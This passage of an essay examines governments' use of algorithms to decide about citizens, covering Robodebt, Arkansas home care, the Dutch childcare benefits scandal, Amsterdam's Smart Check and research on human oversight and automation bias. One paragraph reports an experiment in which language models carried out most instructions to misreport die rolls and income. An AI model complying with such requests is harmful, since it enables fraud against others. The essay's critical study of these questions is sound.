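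Their argument works well for a camera that photographs cars passing a red light. It is weaker for a learning system, because it depends on people being able to know the rules in advance and plan around them. Claimants cannot plan around a score that shifts whenever the office retrains the model. Making the choice in advance does not always prevent favouritism either, since a dishonest developer can pick a model for the result it gives for one person. Removing a caseworker's discretion also removes her chance to notice that someone missed an appointment because they were in hospital.

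Sparks and Jayaram have their own reservation about being judged by programs. When officials judge us, we can judge them in return, and blame or resent them if they treat us badly. Part of the inequality in a caste system is that the lower castes are not supposed to blame the upper ones. We can criticise a program, but it makes no sense to resent one. The frustration they have in mind is like that of arguing with a clerk who has no power to bend a rule. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much our inability to resent a program matters.

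### If machines governed better

Sparks and Jayaram would leave lawmaking to people. Zsolt Kapelner considers handing all of politics to algorithms, in an article in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) issue. Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government, so if experts would govern better than voters, we have a reason to let them. Kapelner points out that if algorithms were more competent still, we would have an even better reason to let them govern. He assumes for the sake of argument that algorithms are more competent, that they do not form a single mind with desires of its own, and that they are independent enough not to be tools of their makers.

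David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the grounds that they might share a bias that nobody has detected, perhaps because most of them come from rich families. Reasonable people can suspect this even if it is false, so we cannot justify the experts' rule to everyone. Citizens could suspect algorithms of hidden bias too, and John Danaher has raised a related worry about their opacity. But Kapelner thinks Estlund's objection fails against algorithms, since we can reasonably suspect democracy of making mistakes too. On Kapelner's view, the suspicion counts against experts because their rule also places some people above others, which algorithms without a will of their own do not do.

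Kapelner still rejects rule by algorithms, because he thinks it would make citizens unfree. Suppose a scientist puts a chip in your brain that switches off your deliberation whenever you face a career decision and picks an option at random. You are less free because your wishes no longer count, even though nobody else's replace them and the scientist never learns what happens to you. Citizens under algorithmic rule would be in a similar position. Their inability to influence politics would also result from an arrangement that people had made and could change, unlike their inability to breathe in space.

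If citizens can vote to switch the algorithms off, their will still counts for something, and the arrangement starts to resemble a parliament that delegates a great deal. Kapelner's objection is strongest when citizens can no longer take the power back. It has less force against one welfare office using one model under a law that parliament can repeal next year, though he warns that even partial automation can reduce democratic control.

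### If the machine were a moral agent

Some of these objections would disappear if a machine could act for moral reasons and commit itself to its decisions. Such a judge could answer for a verdict, so Tasioulas's point about answerability would no longer apply. A litigant could reason with it and perhaps reasonably resent it. Sparks and Jayaram accept in a footnote that their claim about resentment would not hold for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. If consideration requires a mind that can take an interest in someone's case, such a machine might also be able to give consideration.

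Making machines more like us would also remove the best arguments for automation. On Pettit's account, software cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. A machine with a will could dominate people as thoroughly as any official. Kapelner likewise accepts that a single artificial person in charge of a country would face the same objections as a human dictator or a panel of experts.

The arguments of Lazar and of Stone and Mittelstadt would hardly change if machines were moral agents. The investor who would manage her friend's money so well is a moral agent, and so is the brilliant lawyer who starts sentencing people without being appointed a judge, but both lack authorisation. A machine as wise as either of them would need it too, and citizens would still need to be able to check how the machine used its power.

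A machine that makes public decisions would not necessarily need to be elected. Nobody elects caseworkers, and in many countries nobody elects judges. Their authority comes from laws that elected representatives made and can change. A parliament could in principle appoint a machine in the same way, but it would have to keep the power to question, overrule and remove it. Removal might not punish a machine that had no fear of losing its job, but it would return the machine's power to the public.

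## What happened when governments let algorithms decide about citizens?

Governments in Australia, Arkansas and the Netherlands used algorithms that deprived people of money or care for years, although ministers, legislators or judges had the power to stop them. Only the Dutch system learned from data. The other two applied fixed formulas, so comparing the three helps show how much learning contributes to the problem of nobody being accountable for a decision. Amsterdam later built a learning model to avoid another such scandal, tested it on real applicants, and abandoned it.

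### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia describes how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Department of Human Services obtained people's incomes from the tax office, divided them evenly between fortnights, and compared the result with what each person had declared while on benefit. Anyone whose average was higher had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the department decided that they owed money and took it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

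Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn in each fortnight, so averaging income across fortnights gives wrong figures when someone's income varies. In an invented example, a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring that she has no income.

| Dollars per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
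|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What she declared | Nothing to declare, as she was not claiming | 0 |
| What averaging shows | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The tax office correctly records 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system treats this average as undeclared income of 1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefit. If the full benefit is 700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, she would have been entitled to only 200 a fortnight on that income. The department demands 500 back for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, or 6,500, although she owes nothing.

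A woman who actually earned 1,000 every fortnight and concealed it while on benefit would have the same tax record and declarations. Averaging produces the same result in both cases, so at most it gives the department a reason to ask for payslips. But the department treated a missing answer as proof. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme covered supposed overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed evidence about jobs they had left years before.

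Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action against the scheme, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. Beach writes that there are many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

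Many people could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful, and its policy advisers warned that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had failed in his duty by not asking why the advice had changed.

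Once the scheme was running, an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. A ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending the same demands to everyone else. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about the problem in 2017. The Royal Commission thought it was apparent by the start of that year that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, did not halt it. He used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of his power.

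The government settled the class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement that provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment and perhaps receive much more.

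Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, and Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five officials. The anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot use some of the key admissions they made to it.

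Clearing Morrison of corruption does not contradict the Royal Commission, since a minister can neglect his duty to ask questions without being corrupt. But voters waited eight years to learn how the proposal had got through the cabinet, and by then Morrison had already been prime minister. Anyone could have worked out what averaging would do to someone employed for half the year, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines doesn't apply.

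### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department began in January 2016 to set the hours by applying a formula, called Resource Utilization Groups, to the results of a standard assessment.

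The people who lost hours included Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the claimants in the state lawsuit said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. For someone who had eight hours of help a day, a cut of that size would leave about four and a half.

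The claimants won several times, mostly because of how the department had introduced the formula. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports a federal ruling that the department had not adequately notified people of the new way of setting hours. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order protecting the claimants from cuts while their case continued. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen told the department to stop using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected.

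The department responded with an emergency rule that let it carry on, and Griffen held it in contempt of court, as Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court later reversed that finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

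These cases show that procedure matters but can achieve little alone. Ledgerwood won because the department had not explained the change properly, so he did not have to prove how many hours he ought to receive, which would have been difficult. But a department that loses for this reason can publish the same formula with better notice and keep using it.

Arkansas also could not give the decision back to nurses. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* describes an email in which a federal Medicaid official told the state that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" for allotting hours. State officials could therefore say that Washington required an objective tool, while federal officials had not cut anybody's hours themselves.

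By 2019 Arkansas was using a different algorithmic assessment tool to decide who could stay in its home care programme. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* reports that the department ended the care of a woman named Elder on the day it received her appeal. She and others sued, arguing that federal rules required the department to continue their benefits until it had dealt with their appeals.

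### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended letting the tax authorities depart from the rules on benefits in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, arguing that with so many benefits to pay, the service would have to work like a machine, and exceptions would be sand in the gears. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes this exchange in its 2020 inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Parliament passed the benefits law without a general hardship clause. The law dates from 2005, eight years before the tax authorities had a model that could learn.

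The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authorities pay it in advance. For years they reclaimed all of it if a parent had not paid her own share in full. A mother who received 10,000 euros and paid the nursery only 900 of her 1,000-euro share might have to return the whole 10,000. Parents whom officials labelled as fraudsters and who had to repay more than 3,000 euros automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which made them ineligible for an affordable repayment plan. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes evictions, job losses and divorces among the tens of thousands of families affected.

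The learning system arrived in 2013. It compared each new application with old ones that the authorities had classified as correct or incorrect, and gave it a risk score based on several dozen indicators. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payment on those with the highest scores until an official had looked at them, as the hypothetical office does with its 650 flagged claims. The official had no information about why an application had scored highly.

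One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory, and IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the fine that followed. A hand-written checklist could have contained the same indicator, so that kind of discrimination did not require a learning algorithm. But because the model learned what counted as suspicious from officials' earlier verdicts, it could reproduce their prejudices without anybody having written them down as rules. Learning also made the suspicion harder to dispute. An Australian could find the mistake in her debt with a calculator, but neither a Dutch parent nor the official handling her file could find out what had raised the parent's score.

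No one can say how much of the suffering the model caused. The parliamentary inquiry did not investigate risk profiles, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of the harm to them. Much of it came from the rule that parents had to repay everything and from a special team that pursued childcare providers suspected of fraud. In that team's cases, the authorities stopped benefits for whole groups of parents before investigating them individually.

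The managers responsible also had a financial target. The finance ministry gave the benefits service 25 million euros for extra checks on condition that it recovered that amount every year by reducing mistaken payments. Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, testified that he knew about this plan but not that managers were using it to run the service. His successor, Eric Wiebes, said he had not known how officials treated parents in these group cases. The inquiry found that ministers had received signs of trouble but tended to see them as isolated incidents.

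Parents who went to court usually fared no better, because until October 2019 the administrative courts upheld the policy of reclaiming the full benefit, even though the law did not strictly require it. Parliament had passed the harsh law, and ministries then repeatedly gave Parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. Accountability therefore failed at nearly every level from caseworker to voter, mostly for reasons unrelated to software.

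The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it had wrongly accused, though some waited years for the money. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration another 3.7 million euros for keeping an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. Fines are an odd punishment for a public body because it pays them with public money.

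The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* describes the findings of a second parliamentary inquiry, presented in 2024. The committee concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to the injustice, that the patterns behind it persisted, and that it could happen again.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

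Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of screening welfare applications and selecting those that deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It gave its code, and later its results, to journalists, who describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

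The engineers chose a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to a score. They used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for this first version.

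| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The same conflict between definitions of fairness arises with COMPAS. The city chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable when investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, but it is political as well as technical.

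The engineers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. They gave less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had deserved investigation, and more to cases in which such an applicant had not. For applicants with Western nationalities they did the reverse. On the test applications, this removed most of the gap. It also made the model more likely to flag innocent full-time parents, a group whose results the city had not checked.

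In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right people to flag.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data and was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and with so few applications some of it may have been chance. The city had tested the model carefully on one year's applicants, but could not tell from the results how it would treat the next ones. A fixed formula can also be unfair, but people can usually work out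 in advance whom it will hurt.

The city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the engineers to drop age and several other variables from the model. But in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it wrote, so screening everyone this way was disproportionate. The city went ahead, and told its elected council only in the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, complained that councillors were only "being informed".

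Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, after the project had cost roughly half a million euros. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased system, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The prospect of having to defend the model before a forum was enough to stop it, which is much how Bovens describes accountability working. It helped that the city had measured the model's mistakes and that Groot Wassink was willing to end the project even though his staff wanted another year.

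Publishing information about the model was less effective. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and as fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic. A citizen who read only the entry would not learn why the city stopped using the model.

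### Had human officials done better?

After suspicions about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, Dutch tax officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The tax office had also instructed its staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as possible signs of fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Removing the model would not have protected these families from the officials who used it.

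In Arkansas the comparison is less clear. The nurses had given the claimants many more hours of care, but not necessarily the right number, and different nurses may have treated similar patients differently. But a nurse could notice a need the assessment didn't ask about and allow time for it. The formula could account for an unusual need only if one of the questions covered it.

Department staff had averaged incomes before Robodebt, though not in this way. A clerk working through files by hand could have made the same mistake, but would have taken a very long time to make it about 433,000 people, and might have noticed that a claimant had lost her job halfway through the year.

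Amsterdam provides the only real measurement of bias in caseworkers' decisions. To judge its model, the city also checked its caseworkers' work and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. So when Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, he returned applicants to a process the city knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

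Caseworkers can listen to applicants and explain their decisions, but this does little to help an applicant who never learns that caseworkers tend to pick people like her. The city would probably not have discovered this bias without the model. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

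## Does a human reviewer keep the decision human?

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. An official did this in the Dutch benefits system but could not see why an application had scored highly. Whether a reviewer protects anyone depends on what she can find out, how much time she has, whether she knows the work, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the output.

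### What a reviewer needs

In the hypothetical office whose model flagged 650 claims, a caseworker who spent five minutes on each would finish in about 54 hours. If she spent an hour on each, phoning the claimant and asking for missing papers, she would need about four months. Five minutes may be enough to check that the figures on two forms match, but it is hardly enough to learn that a claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital.

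In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes people only to rubber-stamp its results. He cites an estimate that a European border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. People in a self-driving car need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, which is too slow for most emergencies. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each post, and an algorithm chose which posts they saw.

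Lack of time is one of Wagner's seven signs of quasi-automation. The others are that the reviewer is poorly qualified, lacks relevant information, gets little support with distressing work, has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round, carries a great deal of legal liability, and has no real authority to change the result. Formal authority to disagree with the model is not enough if agreeing is safer for the reviewer. If a caseworker clears a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, she will be on record as having ignored a warning, but if she suspends an honest claimant, she will be on record as having followed procedure.

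Wagner also thinks that a reviewer who hardly ever disagrees probably lacks real agency. Whether that's true depends on how accurate the system is. In the hypothetical office, about three quarters of the flags are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would overturn 490 of the 650. One who overturned 65 might look independent, but at least 425 people with correct claims would still lose their payments. If only one flag in a hundred were wrong, a careful reviewer would agree 99% of the time, almost as often as a lazy one who approved everything. To tell them apart, the office could mix in some files with known mistakes.

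Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The main risk is that the software will underrate suitable applicants. The paper lists how well the people hired go on to do their jobs as one outcome of the task, but nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. A recruiter could therefore oversee such a system for years and see little evidence of the mistakes she is supposed to catch.

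### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

Governments have mostly assumed that human reviewers can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, so an agency can escape the restriction by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

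Green then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a clearly mistaken match.

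In several places, American judges have frequently overridden algorithms' recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They have also tended to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that giving officials discretion can add new biases to a system's decisions. These judges were already using their authority to disagree, so the law cannot solve this problem just by strengthening that authority.

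Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied a related possibility, which they call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiments showed no automation bias in that sense, though people may also trust experts too much.

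In another experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A reviewer like this would correct some of the model's mistakes but let through those that matched her prejudices. The mistakes left in the final decisions would then fall more heavily on those minorities, even if the model's own errors fell equally on every group.

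Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had happened shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, people can learn to resist selective adherence, but the experiment cannot show how long the effect would last.

In a larger test of whether reviewers stop discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025).

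An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the advice, so this does not seem to be automation bias. They apparently failed to filter out the discriminatory advice because they paid little attention to either kind. A fairer system would help only a little if the people who make the final decisions are themselves biased.

### When people resist bad advice

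*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, and they had no stake in the questions, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias asked experts to do tasks that fitted their jobs. Some studies of experts on realistic tasks did find it, but the evidence was much weaker.

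The best example of useful review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when a fault had made the tool display the wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may have noticed the errors because they also had the caller's allegations to go on. The Dutch official who saw a high score without any explanation would have found an error harder to notice.

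Even experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement when an AI system disagrees with them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then reassessed each sample with an AI system's estimate in front of them. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the system's side of an important threshold, 25%. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

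The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer errors if correcting them took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Caseworkers are therefore likely to disagree with a system less often if their office makes them write a page of reasons each time they disagree and nothing when they agree.

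Green's conclusion thus seems too general when applied to experts with time and their own sources of information. It is more convincing for the reviewers many public bodies employ, who often have neither. It may also be hard to tell which kind of reviewer an office has. A pathologist can check an estimate against a careful count of the cells, but when reasonable people disagree about what is fair, there is no such answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to prove that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer, which matters for any law that requires oversight.

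A claimant could still ask such a reviewer to justify the decision, but a caseworker who has only five minutes and a red light to go on can easily be blamed for the decision and would find it much harder to justify.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for accidents over which they had little control. She calls this role a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The role "protects the integrity of the technological system", while the person working closest to the machine suffers the consequences.

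*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about her idea, mentions three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable readings. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but the designers, the airline and its trainers had all helped to make those errors likely.

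Someone in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but decided not to charge the company. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had hired her to watch a machine drive for hours, which people do badly. Her case raises the question of whether she was blamed in proportion to the control she had.

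The law can also assign responsibility to operators in advance. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American pilots are legally responsible for a flight even while software controls the plane. This is easier to defend for pilots than for caseworkers, because pilots have years of training and can refuse to take off. Wagner also describes a European aviation regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

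Green worries that agencies and vendors will use oversight policies to shift accountability for a system's harms onto low-level staff. A director can tell parliament that the model "only advises" and that a caseworker signed every suspension. Wagner counts heavy liability as a sign of quasi-automation for the same reason. If a reviewer is heavily liable for a result she has little power to change, her employer may have put her there mainly to take the blame.

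### Giving the machine its instructions

A reviewer comes in after other people have told the system what to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give those instructions. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents instead of an average of 35. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and Köbis and colleagues varied how these participants instructed the machine.

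| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The experiment had 597 participants. In a repeat with 801, people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

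Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that most people do not like to think of themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Philosophers sometimes use the term "moral distance" for the idea that people find it easier to do wrong when they are further removed from the act or its victims.

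Vague instructions cannot fully explain the fall in honesty, since it also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial may also exaggerate the effect a little, because people who chose a middle setting out of the seven may have thought of it as a compromise rather than a lie. Still, the fall from 95% to 15% is very large, and it remained when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

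Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a language model and another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more than they asked humans to. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than humans, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

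Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Explicitly forbidding the model to misreport the rolls reduced its compliance, and worked best at the end of the user's instructions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about what people ask for are less likely to become outdated.

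The experiments suggest a problem that reviewing individual files will not solve. A manager who told caseworkers to treat every missing payslip as proof of fraud would have to put that instruction in writing, and some of them might refuse. She could instead set a learning system to maximise the money recovered, and it could learn that people who cannot find their payslips are easy to recover money from. The Dutch benefits service had a target of this kind. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may find nothing irregular in any of them. In the experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, but a manager with 10,000 claims could not process them all herself.

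### Meaningful human control

If simply having a person in the loop is not enough, we need a better account of what it takes for people to control a system. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it with two conditions:

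- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, someone is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see that a neighbour in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, because his way of deciding does not respond well enough to a reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and machines in an organisation together as one way of deciding, and ask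 the same questions about it.

To test for tracking in the case of the claimant who moved three times to escape a violent partner, we ask whether the office would have decided differently if she had moved for another reason or if the facts in her file had changed. The office fails if the model counts only changes of address and the caseworker's screen has nowhere to record why she moved, even if the caseworker clicks "approve" every time. Robodebt failed this test because it averaged people's income and ignored when they had earned it.

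Tracing explains how someone who was not there can be responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a director may be responsible for a wrong suspension because she chose to run the office in a way that left caseworkers no time to prevent it.

One person has to both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to use it responsibly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same thing could happen in a welfare office. The company might know that most flags are wrong but not feel responsible for the suspensions, while the director feels responsible but believes that most flags are right. Nobody would then be in control,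 even though everyone was acting in good faith.

On this account, people can control a system without approving each output, because the system could track the reasons of the legislators who wrote the rules or of the engineers who built it. People can also improve control by changing the system's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Similarly, an office could keep paying claimants until an investigation ends, so that a wrong flag does them less harm. These measures may do more good than having another person sign off on every case.

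The standard is still incomplete as a test for governments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can have bad goals. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage is in control of it, and so is a minister who uses a harsh model to frighten people out of claiming. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track. In a democracy, the answer should depend on what the public has authorised, and a theory of control alone cannot settle that.

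The requirement that someone be "in a position to understand" is also too easy to meet. A director who could have read the test results but never opened them would seem to qualify. Elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people to be both capable of preventing bad outcomes and motivated to do so, which is a better requirement but harder to verify.

### Does unused moral skill decay?

All of these arrangements need people who can recognise a bad decision. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that automation may gradually leave us with fewer of them. She draws heavily on Aristotle and treats moral judgement as partly a skill, which people acquire by practising on real situations and learning from the results. If machines take over the practice, people may lose moral skills just as many craftsmen lost manual skills when factories mechanised their work. Vallor calls this moral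 deskilling, but she does not think it is inevitable, since technology could also help people develop moral skills.

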